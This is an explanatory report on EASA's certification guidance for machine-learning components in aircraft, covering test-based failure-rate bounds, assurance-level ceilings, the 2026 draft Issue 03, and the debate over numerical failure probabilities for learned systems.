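Suppose an assessment allows a detector to miss the runway on one approach in 1,000, and the developers plan to test it on 10,000 independent approaches. For 95% confidence, they can accept at most four misses, so they must require a measured miss rate of 0.04% or lower. A requirement of 0.1% would be too lenient, because a worse detector could meet it by luck. With 100,000 approaches, they could accept 83 misses, or 0.083%. If they instead relied on a training-data bound with a gap of 8.7%, no requirement would be strict enough, because even a measured miss rate of zero would only show that the true rate is at most 8.7%. In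 such cases, EASA suggests constraining the training to get a stronger bound, or changing the system's architecture.

EASA warns that these errors are "quantities on average" and says applicants should take this into account. It provides for this mainly in step 8. If the test includes enough foggy approaches, for example, this step can show that a model does badly in fog.

Quantitative assessments also cover only part of the uncertainty. EASA distinguishes aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness such as sensor noise or noisy labels, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, such as training data that don't cover the whole operational design domain. In quantitative assessments, applicants must account for aleatory uncertainty. They address epistemic uncertainty through the learning assurance objectives, most of which concern how they collect data, train and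 verify. If no test image shows a wet runway in low sun, that gap is epistemic, and EASA mostly relies on careful work to prevent it. In a footnote, EASA acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs further investigation.

### A ceiling on criticality

In Issue 02, EASA will at first accept only learned components with no items at assurance levels A or B, the two most critical. The table shows this limit, the usual target for each level, and the failure-free operating time needed to demonstrate that target.

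| Assurance level | Failure condition | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Learned items accepted at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | Yes |
| C | Major | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | Yes |
| B | Hazardous | $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | No |
| A | Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | No |

The limit falls about where testing becomes impractical, but EASA gives other reasons. It has little operating experience with its guidance, and for several difficult objectives it has no accepted way to show compliance at the highest levels. EASA also does not let designers lower the level of items inside a learned component, as they sometimes can in conventional systems when an independent item provides a backup. Models trained without labels are limited to level D or below, partly because their generalization is harder to bound. EASA does not yet accept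 models that keep learning in service.

Applicants don't have to show a number for minor conditions, so the link from bounds to failure probabilities matters mainly for major conditions, at least while the ceiling remains. A target of $10^{-5}$ per hour is demanding, but a developer might be able to support it with tests and then check it in service.

EASA requires applicants to decide in advance which data to record in operation, and to set metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking whether their design assumptions still hold. One method it suggests is to repeat the initial safety analysis with in-service data, which could reveal a change in operating conditions that the original test set did not cover.

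### The June 2026 draft

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its guidance on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge), and systems that a person supervises remotely or that operate with nobody present.

It also splits LM-04 in two, according to Christensen and colleagues. Objective S-LM-06 covers bounds given a priori, and SU-LM-14 covers generalization shown a posteriori. This makes sense because EASA had put LM-04 in the step that prepares for training but allowed a fallback that comes from testing, which happens much later.

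The a priori objective could be hard to meet if EASA interprets it strictly. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds depend on the trained model, so developers can't compute their final values before training. That leaves bounds like the VC bound, which depend only on the family of models and the number of examples and are usually the loosest. Christensen and colleagues expect learning-theory bounds for large networks to remain too loose to meet this objective. Their own method checks a collision-avoidance network at every point of a grid, and they see the split as an advantage for it because an exhaustive check directly satisfies the a posteriori objective. For a camera model, the a posteriori evidence would have to come from a held-out test, which would require a lot of data.

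mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, describes another proposed change, based on "net safety benefit". If an applicant shows that a system makes operations safer overall, an EASA board could lower its required assurance level by one step. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and the level could not fall below a set minimum. Under Issue 02's ceiling, a step from B to C would make some currently excluded components eligible. But accidents during airline landings are so rare that demonstrating the benefit through a comparison like Waymo's would take far longer than Waymo's did. The post also describes "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside normal operations to collect real data before it has any influence on a flight. That data could supply the representative inputs that test sets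 lack.

### Rules, research and standards in preparation

EASA is also developing formal rules. In November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. A second proposal, due in 2026, was to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02, so the request for bounds could become part of the rules.

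EASA hoped that research would make the request more practical, and in Issue 02 it expected results from MLEAP, a two-year European project on approving machine learning, to refine its advice on LM-04, LM-14 and SA-01-8. The project studied methods for assessing generalization, data and robustness. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* proposes a grid for selecting methods that check whether a dataset is complete and representative of its target domain. The grid addresses the assumption of representative data, on which every test bound depends, but it does not remove the difficulty with training-data bounds. Christensen and colleagues still describe that difficulty in 2026 much as EASA did in 2024.

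The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are jointly writing a document that may become for learned components what DO-178C is for software. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE numbers its version 6983. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) notes that a draft was open for consultation in 2025, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives a target completion date of December 2026. The document is titled a "process standard", but following a process can include producing measurements. Christensen and colleagues describe a certification argument for an earlier hybrid collision-avoidance system. The argument uses formal verification of generalization and measured performance as evidence for the standard's objectives.

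The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. Christensen and colleagues describe both the roadmap and EASA's Concept Paper as initial guidance, but all the detailed objectives they use to assess their own system come from EASA. The FAA's general circular on system safety has no special rule for learned components, so an applicant has to agree with the FAA on whether a network's errors count as "statistically controllable".

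### Approvals so far

Approval of learned systems for aircraft was still at an early stage in 2026. In February, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) described EASA's guidance as an effort to establish a certification process. In a paper for a September meeting of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that industry was already exploring AI to assist aircrew. The paper lists EASA's guidance, rulemaking and research but no approved airborne system, so it offers no precedent for an approval based on a model's failure probability.

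The likely first approvals are modest in scope. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* names systems that warn pilots of a possible runway overrun, followed by traffic detection. An alerting system leaves the decision to the pilots, so its failure will often be less severe than the failure of a system that steers the aircraft. The severity still depends on the installation, and a badly timed false alarm can also cause harm. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* also lists visual landing and runway incursion detection among the uses industry is working on.

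Engineers are also preparing a learned model that will run on board a helicopter and estimate its weight. It presumably uses a limited number of flight measurements, which would make it easier to certify than a model that uses camera images. EASA considers the limits of the operational design domain relatively simple to monitor for low-dimensional inputs, such as tables of sensor values, and much harder to monitor for images.

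Work on some research systems has gone further, producing arguments for certification that an authority could accept, though not approvals. Christensen and colleagues cite a runway-sign classifier that its developers presented in 2023 as certifiable at level C under largely conventional processes. Durand and colleagues included a numerical limit in their certification argument for a runway detector, although their illustrative estimate exceeded it.

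### The dispute over numbers

Pai and Durand and colleagues want a learned component to have both an assurance level and a failure probability, because errors remain even after good development work. Two teams could follow the same process equally well, yet one could produce a detector that misses one runway in 50 and the other a detector that misses one in 50,000. A test would easily reveal this difference, which would not show in records of the process. A numerical limit on failure probability also lets engineers include the network in a fault tree.

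The opposing view is that nobody knows enough to justify such numbers. They hold for the distribution the test data came from, and at $10^{-7}$ or below almost nobody can measure them. EASA says that, for conventional software, authorities consider recognized methods to reduce the risk from errors "to an adequate level of confidence". Extending this approach to machine learning would spare applicants from calculating probabilities that depend mainly on unverifiable assumptions.

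However, the methods do not carry over well to neural networks. Engineers who test critical software measure how much of the code their tests run, because untested code can reveal missing tests or code that isn't needed. In a neural network, nearly every input involves all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage without showing much about the network's behavior. Process assurance also has hardly any track record for learned components, despite its long record for conventional software. It is most credible at levels C and D, where developers can also measure failure rates directly and have little reason not to.

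Others would avoid the problem by limiting learned components to minor roles or using conventional equipment to guard against their failures. Littlewood and Strigini gave the same advice for software in 1993, and EASA's ceiling follows it for now. Even within that ceiling, EASA expects systems to detect inputs from outside their domain and to have other functions that keep the aircraft safe when such inputs occur. A verified backup can provide most of the required safety, so the network's own target can be lenient enough for tests to support.

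This works if a conventional monitor can tell when the network is wrong. A simple calculation of speed, distance and braking could check an overrun warning. The obvious monitor for a landing camera would be a conventional program that finds runways in images, but such programs are hard to write, which is why manufacturers turned to neural networks. The monitors that Dario and colleagues tested on a runway detector caught only slightly more errors than rejecting images at random would have. Satellite navigation can provide an independent check where available, but a system that always depends on it loses much of the camera's benefit. Confining learned components to minor roles also has a safety downside if they would prevent accidents in larger ones, which is the reasoning behind the proposed net safety benefit.

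For levels C and D, EASA combines all three approaches, and the positions differ little. They conflict over levels A and B, where no feasible test can establish the failure rate. An authority would have to accept process evidence alone, accept a number that depends on assumptions about independence, or continue to refuse approval. The case for process evidence would be stronger if components developed under the new guidance met their targets in service. EASA says it will revisit its ceiling as experience accumulates, but the first experience will come from less critical components. Their targets would be $10^{-5}$ per hour at the strictest, so even a perfect record would be little evidence that the same process can achieve $10^{-7}$.
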